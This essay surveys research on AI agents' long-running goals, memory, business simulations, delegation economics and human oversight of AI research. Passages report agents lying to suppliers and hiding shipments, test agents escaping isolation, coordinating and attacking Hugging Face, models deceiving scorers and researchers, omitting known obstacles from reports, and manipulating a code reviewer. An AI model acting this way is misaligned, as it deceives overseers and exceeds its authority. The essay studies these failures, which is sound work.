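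In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents in a simulated stock-trading job an explicit goal, then put them under pressure to pursue a competing one. All the models they tested, which were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, drifted to some extent. The best agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra support from its harness, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Drift increased along with the models' tendency to repeat patterns as the context grew longer.

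Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. These models mostly resisted the pressure when they started fresh, but many drifted when the researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. A company could easily create this situation by upgrading its agent to a new model halfway through a project, or by having one agent take over another's work.

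At 50,000 tokens a day, 100,000 tokens is two days' work, so these experiments can't establish how agents behave over months. Longer runs exist, but they are mostly single cases. Vals AI, an evaluation company, had GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that an exploding monster destroyed the chest where Astra had stored its most valuable items and the bed that marked its restart point, which wiped out most of its progress. Astra then spent several hours doing almost nothing but farming potatoes.

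Vals AI described the model as appearing defeated, but Astra may just have kept doing what it was already doing. Farming was a sensible first step, because a player who has lost everything needs food. Astra didn't return to the larger goal for hours, though it still got further than any previous AI system. We can't tell from one run how often such delays happen.

Engineers can easily guard against an agent forgetting its goal by having the harness restate it before every step. This doesn't help if the agent remembers the goal but misinterprets it. Zvi blames the mission creep he sees in GPT-6.2 Astra on its pursuit of high scores from AI graders, and repeating the instruction won't correct that.

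### Whether notes can replace learning

Even an agent that never forgot its goal might not improve at pursuing it. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, considers this failure to improve the main obstacle to AI systems replacing employees. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he compares it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student. However good the instructions became, nobody could play well just from reading them. Patel thinks people are valuable at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up many small improvements. An agent that loses what it has learned at the end of each session has to start over in the next one.

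Karpathy largely agreed when Patel interviewed him in October 2025. According to Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy suggested that sleep lets people keep some of what happened during the day, and that language models have no natural equivalent. Training a model on its own reflections is hard. If you ask a model ten times to think about a book chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are nearly the same, and training on them makes the model worse.

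He also described a failure he had seen while programming. He had written his own version of a standard component for training a model on several processors at once, and AI coding tools kept trying to put the standard one back. Zvi had noticed the same behavior, and wrote that telling a model about such an exception doesn't overcome its expectations. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on notes, because the model had the information, unlike in the contractor example, and still followed the habits in its weights.

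On the other side, Zvi cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's point that in theory you can put everything in the context window. Zvi adds that developers had made remarkably little effort to improve memory or imitate continual learning by other means. He thinks the more important difference is sample efficiency, meaning that people learn more from each example than models do. He doubts that continual learning is a distinct ability.

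Today's context windows can't hold everything an agent would encounter in a year of work. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which a person could read in roughly 50 hours, while an employee works about 2,000 hours in her first year. The agent therefore has to select which lessons to keep. An employee also forgets most of her year, so what matters is whether the lessons the agent keeps are enough to do the job.

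Written notes are probably enough for plain facts. The agents that Wu and colleagues tested did well once they had the user's relevant preference in writing. A written warning about a contractor also has advantages over an employee's memory, because a manager can read it, correct it, and copy it to a thousand other agents. The saxophone argument applies better to skills that are hard to put into words, such as judging how interested a head of nursing is from the tone of her reply. But the agent could keep the same past replies and outcomes in its notes that a company might train a model on. It might learn a good deal from them, though not necessarily as much as the person who wrote the emails did.

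Later research partly supports both sides. Zhang and colleagues' playbook method raised an agent's average accuracy on AppWorld from about 42% to about 59% without changing any weights. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported from early access that the model stays coherent over billions of tokens in a single thread. No context window is close to that large, so the coherence must depend on summaries, files or other memory outside the current text. The report reflects the impressions of enthusiastic users doing engineering work. Software is also a favorable case because the code records what the agent has done, while a hospital sale leaves no comparable record of why someone said no.

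Other researchers have tried changing a model's weights during use. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, published at the end of 2025, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues had a model train some of its own weights to predict the text as it read. At 128,000 tokens, it ran 2.7 times as fast as a standard model that consults the whole text at every step, and it predicted text about as well. But the standard model was much better at finding a specific detail in a long document. The weights retained the gist of the text, so a system like this could learn how hospitals write emails but would also need notes to keep details such as the date a contractor missed.

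*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) came closer to what Patel wants. A model usually does a task better with a worked example in its context, so the researchers used the model with the example as a teacher and trained the same model, without the example, to give similar answers. Ordinary training on examples often makes a model worse at skills it learned earlier, but with this method one model learned several skills in sequence without that loss. The method needs good demonstrations, but an agent in a new market often has only its own attempts and a few ambiguous replies.

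None of this work followed an agent through months of one job, so Patel's claim about seasoned workers remains open. The evidence does count against the strict version of that claim, that an agent can't improve at all without new weights. Companies also have practical reasons to prefer notes to retraining. They can delete a false note in a second, but removing a bad lesson from a model's weights is difficult. If they trained a separate model for each customer, they would also have to test each one.

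### A simulated year in business

The best-known test of holding a goal over a long period is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, the founders of the start-up Andon Labs, published the original version in February 2025. In that version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $2,218. The one person who tried it finished with $844 after five hours. But every model had some runs that collapsed. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had closed, and when the simulation kept charging a $2 daily fee, it tried to report the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

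Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. Typically an agent misread something, such as when a delivery would arrive, and then built on the mistake for the rest of the run. A larger window alone wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent also needed to check its first explanation.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder than the first version and has better tools, including ones for notes and reminders. The agent again starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as possible. It searches for suppliers, negotiates by email, moves stock to the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a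 summary of the rules, gives the context limit as 69,000 tokens, with older text trimmed automatically. At that limit, the agent writes roughly a thousand times as much as it can see at once.

The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with the results for three newer models from its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each balance is an average over five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
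|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

According to Andon Labs, the top models use their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of getting worse. This is a change from 2025 and shows that an agent can run a small, well-defined business for a simulated year with a short context and good notes. The models now differ more in commercial skill, especially in finding cheap suppliers. Newer models aren't always better at this, since Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5.

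Agents also remain far below what Andon Labs thinks is possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate of roughly $63,000 for a strong human strategy, about four times Astra's balance. The best score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take almost five more years to reach the estimate. But the estimate is a calculation, not the result of a person playing for a year, and progress may not stay linear.

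Gullibility was one of the clearer weaknesses. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before receiving an order specification, and the supplier had gone out of business. GPT-5.1 also bought cans of soda for $2.40 each. Later GPT models made far more money in the same simulation, so better models probably have much less of this problem.

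Andon Labs notes that models still misremember prices all the time. To avoid mistaking these errors for lies, it counts a false statement as a lie only if the correct figure was in the model's context, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. All three September models lied by this standard. Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged the resulting amounts. Astra earned the most and never lied, so deception isn't necessary for a high score.

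Grok 4.7 went further and wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. Good notes help an agent keep its goal, but they can also make a bad habit permanent, because the agent treats the policy as an established rule each time it rereads them.

An agent can also perform steadily for a year without learning. Its balance can rise every month because it has more stock and money, even if its decisions don't improve. To measure learning, Andon Labs could run a second simulated year twice, with the same starting money and new suppliers, once with the agent's notes from the first year and once without. The difference in profit would be a direct estimate of how much the notes helped.

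### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same job in an office in 2025. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop at Anthropic under the name Claudius. According to Willison's *Project Vend*, it had a notes tool, web search, and a Slack channel where customers could talk to it. Customers soon talked it into discounts, and it sold tungsten cubes at a loss. It once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. When an employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all customers were staff, Claudius announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but expected a better setup and better models to fix most of the failures.

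Both improved in the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025. Claudius ran first on Claude Sonnet 4 and later on 4.5. It had a customer database, could see what it had paid for each item, and could collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that the shop became profitable and that weeks with negative margins largely ended.

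Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to manage it. The Decoder reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. However, Seymour approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that Claudius forwarded, and refunds and store credits rose. A second agent built on a similar model is likely to share the first one's weaknesses. The required price checks look like a better explanation for the recovery because they prevented specific mistakes, but Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

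The profit also depended on who the customers were. That same month, the Wall Street Journal hosted a kiosk run by two Claude agents, a shopkeeper and a chief executive. Journalists set out to manipulate it into giving its stock away. Futurism reports that the kiosk started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. So neither newer models nor an AI manager had fixed Claudius's gullibility by the end of 2025, at least against people trying hard to exploit it.

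In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a physical shop, Andon Market in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the Claude-based agent that runs it, Luna, which has $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that by September the shop was losing money fast, and a visiting reporter had found no customers and nothing useful to buy. Rent alone is $90,000 a year, so the location would have been hard for a human manager too. But choosing stock that people want is a basic part of the job, and Luna's poor choices reflect a failure of judgment that better memory alone wouldn't fix.

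### Open-ended goals in the AI Village

The AI Village, which the nonprofit Sage launched in April 2025, gave agents much less specific goals. Several models each had a computer and shared a group chat, and the public could watch them work for a few hours each day. Their first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could for it, and they raised roughly $2,000 in about a month. They then organized an event in a San Francisco park, where 23 people came to hear a story the agents had written. A human volunteer helped on the day.

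The agents struggled to click the right buttons on ordinary websites because of limits in their tools and vision. They also spent hours trying to use a contact list that didn't exist, because one agent had made a false claim about it in the group chat and the others treated it as fact. Shared memory can spread an error as easily as a useful lesson, and an agent that checks a claim only against the chat will find several other agents that agree with it. In a later project, the agents recruited 39 people for an experiment but left out the condition they had meant to test. They kept working towards the goal without noticing that the result could no longer answer their question.

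These were 2025 models, and computer use has improved greatly since. The trouble with open-ended goals has lasted longer, judging by Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which agents have to come up with their own business ideas and make a profit in the real world. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30. Every business had $1,000, a bank account, web hosting and email, and no human could help. The rules banned cold outreach and required delivery within 24 hours.

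All 15 businesses lost money, so an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have finished ahead of them. Claude's five businesses made 11 sales in total and lost an average of $203. Gemini's made one sale and lost an average of $256. Astra's made no sales but ranked first because they had the smallest average loss, $89.

Memory was probably not the main problem, since the test lasted only 77 hours. The agents had trouble finding something that strangers wanted to buy, which is the part of high agency that comes before persistence. But that is also very little time to find customers, and many good businesses would show a loss that early. With several months, the agents could drop failed ideas and apply what they learned to new ones. Giving people the same money and rules would show how much of the loss came from the agents rather than the task.

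## Being allowed to act: scope, trust and responsibility

The agents in Andon Labs' business test could lose money only because Andon Labs had given them bank accounts and accepted the risk. However capable an agent is, it can't spend, sign or publish anything until a person or company lets it, and whoever does so has to answer for the result. If an agent promises a hospital that its scheduling software enforces nurses' legal rest breaks, and the software doesn't, the hospital will hold the company that sells the software responsible, because the agent has no money to pay damages and no job to lose. Before widening an agent's scope, meaning the set of actions it may take, a company therefore needs some idea of how often the agent will be wrong and how much harm its mistakes would do.

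### When a company can stop checking

Suppose a manager reads every contract the agent drafts before it goes to a hospital. Reading one costs $50 of her time and catches every error, while an error that reached the hospital would cost the company $10,000. If p is the probability that a contract is right, sending it unread costs the company an average of (1 − p) × $10,000. The company should drop the check only when

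(1 − p) × loss < cost of checking

which rearranges to

p > 1 − (cost of checking / loss)

With these numbers, the agent has to be right more than 99.5% of the time. An agent that is right 99% of the time would lose the company an average of $100 per contract to save $50. Horvitz's threshold is for deciding whether to act on a guess about what the user wants, whereas this one is for deciding whether a person needs to look first. Accuracy above 99.5% is a demanding standard, since nobody has yet shown that agents are 99% reliable even on short tasks. But the accuracy an agent needs varies widely with the circumstances.

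| Circumstances | Accuracy needed to drop the $50 check |
|---|---|
| An error costs $10,000 | 99.5% |
| The company notices 90% of errors in time to undo them for $500 each | 96.6% |
| Software catches 90% of errors before anything goes out | 95% |
| An error costs $10 million | 99.9995% |

When the company can undo most errors, the average error costs $1,450, and $1,000 of that comes from the 10% that nobody notices in time. Being able to undo errors therefore helps little if no one looks for them. The figure for software assumes that it costs almost nothing to run and that the errors it misses are no worse than the ones it catches. A checker built on the same model as the agent might miss the errors that matter most, much as Claudius's AI manager approved most of the requests for lenient treatment that Claudius forwarded.

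Insurance premiums have to cover what the insurer expects to pay out, so if the agent is wrong 1% of the time, full cover has to cost more than $100 per contract, which is more than the manager's check. Insurance can still make sense for a small company that couldn't survive one very large loss. But it also gives the company a reason to be careless. If the policy pays 90% of each loss and the premium doesn't depend on checking, an error costs the company only $1,000, and the company would stop checking once the agent was 95% accurate, even though the total damage from each error is the same. An insurer that understood this would insist on the checks. The same problem arises without insurance when the harm falls on somebody else, such as nurses who work illegal shifts. The law can correct this by making the company pay for the harm.

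The company also has to estimate p. An agent that is wrong 0.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of producing 600 correct contracts in a row. To be 95% confident that the agent's error rate is below 0.5%, a manager needs about 600 checks without an error, which cost $30,000. If she finds one error, she needs about 950 checks in total. The results apply only to one model in one harness doing one kind of work, so she has to repeat at least some of the checks whenever the company upgrades the model.

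For a $10 million error, she would need about 600,000 clean cases, more than a company selling to hospitals will ever have. The company would do better to keep such actions out of the agent's scope, for instance by not giving the agent a tool that can change the rest-break rules.

### What the July incident showed

Agents can get around limits on their scope. In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity tests in which each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave one another messages, and later got onto the internet. An independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company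 that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test, but nobody had told them to cooperate. They set up projects that would help all of them and divided the work. Wijk and colleagues found that one agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 runs, nine had received work that traced back to this agent. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job, pausing it and objecting to it. Some took part in experiments that could ruin their own scores, because the results would help the group.

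The agents were also persistent. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. People would call a human team high-agency if it found its own subgoals, organized itself without a manager and kept going for days on problems like these.

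The agents did much worse at judging what was worth doing. Most of them had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include that check, so this work didn't improve their scores. A good employee given an impossible task would have told her manager it was impossible.

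The incident also shows how badly agents can misunderstand authority. OpenAI describes one that hesitated because its instructions didn't cover acting against an outside company. Another agent, which had no right to authorize an attack, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and went ahead. Some agents did refuse, including one that reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." The models could therefore recognize the limit, but that didn't reliably stop them.

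The test was about hacking, and OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products, so the results don't show how often an office agent will exceed its scope. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol and most of the rest to an unreleased model that OpenAI called highly persistent. He adds that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, though they put great effort into deceiving the scorer. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, so their smaller counts are approximate.

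OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. This suggests that scope, like persistence, depends heavily on the software around the model. OpenAI also says its current monitoring, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weaker evidence, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring techniques using what it learned from this incident, and a new kind of misbehavior might be harder to spot. METR and Redwood didn't examine the safeguards.

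OpenAI now trains its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken, and rewards them for how they do a task as well as for finishing it. This training needs care because an agent selling to hospitals would never close a sale if it stopped at every refusal. The agent should keep going when a hospital committee postpones a decision, but it should not go below a minimum price set by its manager. Both look like obstacles to the sale, so the agent has to understand who set each limit and why.

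### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, had trouble with the same distinction, and in late September the company dropped its plan to release the model in October. Summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model should have been much better at handling tasks without human help, but that in internal tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. OpenAI put it more mildly, saying that the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users about the work it had done (quoted in Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

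OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks later, and published its safety report on the model, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on November 17. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI had also resumed training its most capable systems, but only after cutting off their internet access. Like withholding the tool that changes rest-break rules, this restriction doesn't depend on the model's good behavior.

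Agents still seem to have trouble reporting honestly on their work. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work. For example, an agent might tell its manager that it had connected a hospital's staff records without mentioning that the records for two wards had failed to load.

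Such omissions make human checks less valuable. If the manager relies on the agent's report and catches only half of its errors, then at 99% accuracy the company pays $50 for each check and still loses an average of $50 to the errors she misses. The total is $100, the same as it would lose without checking. Checking would therefore stop saving money at a lower accuracy, even though the agent had become less trustworthy. The company should find a better check, such as counting the records in each ward, before deciding that it doesn't need one.

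Tests before release can catch some of this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, exceed their permissions, hide obstacles or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents. But models increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI found, to its surprise, that models which reason a lot about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the tests are useful for comparing models, but they are less useful for estimating how often a particular company's agent will overstep.

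### How much agency people want to buy

Even if agents kept to their scope, buyers might not want to give them a wide one. A couple who hire a wedding planner want her to choose flowers and music, and to deal with a late caterer without phoning them. They don't want her to fix a family quarrel so that the seating plan works better. On this argument, market pressure discourages companies from building either agents that do nothing unasked or agents with very high agency.

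The reply is that the couple assume she would handle the quarrel badly. If they knew she was excellent with families and money too, they might ask her for something much broader, such as making their lives easier. People would then be asking for moderate agency because they have limited trust in agents, and that trust would grow as agents got better.

This is probably right about things the couple control, such as their own budget. It is less convincing about the quarrel, because an uncle who refuses to sit near his sister never hired the planner, and the couple can't consent on his behalf. The hospital's head of nursing hasn't hired the sales agent either, and she could reasonably object to it lobbying her colleagues behind her back, however well it understood the hospital's politics.

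Competition could also push companies to let agents do more before the agents are reliable enough. Suppose two companies use the same agent to draft contracts, and only one of them checks its work. At 99.8% accuracy, the company that doesn't check is $30 better off per contract, so its rival has good reason to follow. At 98%, skipping the check saves $50 per contract but loses an average of $200. Even so, the company that skips it has a 55% chance of getting through its first 30 contracts without an error. It could cut its prices and win customers before the losses appeared, and its rival might drop the check too.

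AI companies face similar pressure. Bloomberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as being in a heated battle for business customers, and reports that OpenAI promoted GPT-6.2 Astra as beating Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on multistep professional work at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI still held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite this competition, so competitive pressure doesn't always stop a company from delaying a release. But a seven-week delay is a fairly small sacrifice, and it came after a very public failure.

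### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers would set a limit that holds regardless of competition. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the next three, the model chooses between paths, then selects tools, then decides which steps to take and when to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code beyond the constraints its developers set. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked in 2026.

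Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow with each level of autonomy. For instance, a factual error may lead a model that picks tools to pick the wrong one, while in an agent that takes many steps, the error can affect every later step. A fully autonomous agent could also override human control. They therefore prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

Their evidence is a review of research, product marketing and news reports, so it can show how things might go wrong but not how often. They also find that some benefits grow with autonomy, such as how much an agent can help with less guidance. Risk that rises with each level of autonomy doesn't by itself show that the highest level is never worth it. When an action can be undone and a mistake would do little harm, the benefits of giving up control can outweigh the risks. Their position is much stronger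 for actions that could cause enormous losses, where no realistic record could show that an agent was safe enough.

The July incident supports their worry but also exposes a difficulty with their distinction. OpenAI had set constraints that nominally confined its agents, but the agents became more autonomous than OpenAI intended by getting past them. A rule that permits only semi-autonomous agents therefore requires developers to show that their agents will not be able to get past the constraints.

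### Designing work around people

Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, thinks companies should want to keep people involved. He thinks AI companies are trying to build agents that organize themselves and need people only to give instructions and evaluate the output, and he sees the Hugging Face incident as a distorted version of that. One software company already runs a "dark factory" in which people decide what to build but don't write or review the code. Mollick accepts that this can make sense for software, where tests can show whether something works.

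For most organizations, Ethan Mollick and his research partner Lilach Mollick propose a "Twilight Factory", in which agents still do most of the work but one of them decides when to involve a person. That agent should seek approval before any agent spends money, contacts outsiders or opens sensitive material, and bring people in where their judgment would improve the work. Ethan Mollick saw the need for such approval on a small scale when an agent emailed one of his colleagues. He had once given it permission to send email without thinking about what that would allow later.

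The weak point is relying on the agent to decide when to ask for permission. In Proactivity-Gym, agents were poor at judging how far a user wanted them to go, and they often asked again for permission they already had. A company could avoid part of this problem by having the harness stop every payment above a set amount. The agent would then need judgment only for cases that no fixed rule covers.

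Approval also fails if the agent can manipulate the person who gives it. In a stress test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an outside software project. A person had to approve the code, so the model invented supporters to pressure him. The test caused no harm, and the institute doesn't know whether the model understood that the people were real. But the delegation arithmetic assumes that the reviewer has accurate information, and here the agent was trying to deceive him.

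Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, reject delegation as the normal way to work with AI. They point out that the "human in the loop" often just starts the task and waits for the result. They want agents that show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps, respond fast enough for a real conversation, and let people steer throughout.

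They illustrate the first of these with an imaginary world without open-source software, in which coding agents learned to produce only finished programs that no human could read. Programmers would find that dystopian because they couldn't follow or build on the agents' work. Real coding agents are easier to work with partly because developers could train them on public code repositories, which record how programmers revise their work. Law and medicine have no comparable public record, so Unger and Narayanan want researchers to collect one.

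Their proposal could keep people involved longer than the usual approach would. If visible reasoning cut the cost of checking a contract from $50 to $5, skipping the check would save money only once the agent was 99.95% accurate. Visible reasoning would also let a manager correct a misunderstanding before the agent had built a month of work on it.

Constant steering takes a lot of human time, though. Suppose an agent does ten skilled-human hours of work in one hour. If a person steers it throughout, the human direction ratio is 0.1. If she instead spends five minutes giving instructions and ten checking the result, the ratio is 0.025. Collaboration would have to produce noticeably better work to justify four times as much human attention. It may well do so when a person can recognize a good result but can't describe it in advance. Unger and Narayanan present their ideas as a tentative research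 program, so we don't yet know how large the gain would be.

### Whether the checker has to be human

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, expects companies to keep needing human experts for oversight, auditing, accountability and high-level strategy. One person replied that AI might do these new jobs better than people from the start, so humans would never get a chance to become competitive at them. The same person warned that a misaligned AI might do such jobs well because doing so served its own purposes.

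The reply is plausible for auditing. OpenAI already uses models to review other models' actions, and says its review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. Accountability, unlike auditing, requires someone a hospital can sue or a regulator can fine. But a company can be accountable without a person reading every contract. It might accept liability for everything its agents sign and employ one human auditor to sample their work. People would then keep legal responsibility while spending very little time on it, as long as the automated checks were good enough.

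A good record alone is a weaker answer to the warning about misaligned AI. An agent might behave well for 600 contracts to gain wider permissions, then behave differently once it had them. A company would need other evidence, such as from monitoring the agent's reasoning, or limits that hold even if the agent tries to get around them.

### Whether companies will hand over control

*AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a newsletter essay on METR's result for Claude Mythos, argues that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade American companies to hand over control. That fits the delegation arithmetic, because a manager who knows an agent has a longer time horizon at 50% success still knows very little about whether it is right 99.5% of the time.

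A survey of companies that use agents would be more useful if it recorded what the agents may do without approval and how large a loss they could cause. A simple count would include both a company that lets an agent draft replies for staff to approve and one that lets it sign contracts, without showing how much authority each agent has. Recording how often reviewers change what agents propose would also help to separate agents that lack permission from agents that lack judgment.

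## AI research as a test: how much human direction remains

AI companies are better placed than most to find out how much agents do without help, because they use agents in their own research and can log what the agents do. They also have strong reasons to delegate, since nearly all the work happens on computers they control and any improvement in their agents speeds up the research that leads to the next ones.

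Suppose a team at an AI company wants its agents to make better use of their notes during long jobs. Someone first has to choose the question, such as whether agents fail because they never write a lesson down or because they can't find it later. Someone then has to design the experiment, which might compare agents that search their own notes with agents that automatically get the right note. The team then has to build the test environment and run thousands of attempts, some of which will crash. If the agents with the right note score four points higher, someone has to interpret the result, which includes checking that the note didn't give away the answer. Finally, the team decides whether to spend another month on the problem or drop it.

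A high-agency researcher does all of this after hearing only that the agents keep repeating their mistakes. By late 2026, AI agents do much of the middle of such a project, and people do most of the beginning and the end.

### Building and running the experiment

The evidence for delegation is strongest for building, which mostly means writing code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that research output also grew eightfold, but every economic model Kwa (2026) tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's total output.

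That conclusion assumes the code is as good as before and no more verbose. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same thing, the eightfold increase in lines is only a fourfold increase in work done. Kwa presents the estimate as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it. But even a much smaller increase would mean agents do a large share of the building.

Agents are also well suited to running experiments. Someone has to notice when a run crashes, restart it and watch for strange numbers, often overnight. Monitoring training runs was among the tasks OpenAI's agents did best, with a 79% success rate. An agent that fails at this can waste a lot of computing power, so people still have a reason to check on it.

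Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

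People had supplied the questions and the agents had managed the engineering, so the weakness was probably in the other steps, such as designing the experiments and interpreting the results. Two projects are a very small sample. Researchers may also be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question, though they know better than almost anyone which shortcuts would make an answer worthless.

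### Choosing, designing and interpreting

Agents can propose experimental designs, but people still have to select and repair them. When METR's researchers scored AI-designed evaluations in November, the best models had only just reached borderline acceptable quality. In the notes project, an agent could easily propose ten comparisons, but the researcher would still have to notice that agents could score well on three of them without using their notes.

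METR has also tried to measure this kind of research ability in money. Its test, based on the NanoGPT speedrun, gives each model an expenditure horizon in dollars instead of hours of human work, and the horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Dollars suit research better than hours in one respect, because a researcher who tests forty bad ideas has to pay for forty experiments, even if she thought of the ideas quickly.

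Even the top figure is below the $10,000 that METR allowed for a single run, and far less than a leading AI company spends on research. But an agent might do better on a new problem like the notes project, where nobody has tried the obvious ideas yet, unlike in the speedrun.

Interpretation is harder to study separately, because a mistake in it can look like a success. An agent that reports a four-point gain has finished its task, and only someone who suspects the result will look for the leaked answer. The two rejected projects suggest that people can't yet leave interpretation to agents. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than its predecessor to leave out obstacles it knew about, which is another reason for a person to look at the raw results.

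People also still choose the research questions. When OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", it said that its staff set the company's research priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control at Anthropic. Neither account is evidence that agents would choose badly. The companies may not have let them try, because a bad choice could waste months of expensive computing.

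People and agents share the decisions about what to do next. Within a task, agents make these decisions constantly, such as what to change when a test fails. People mostly decide which experiment to run next, which takes the same judgment as choosing the original question. This division may well shift gradually, as researchers let agents run two experiments before reporting back, then five.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

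None of this evidence measures how much AI speeds up a company's overall progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, tries to estimate this for Anthropic. METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with data on computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

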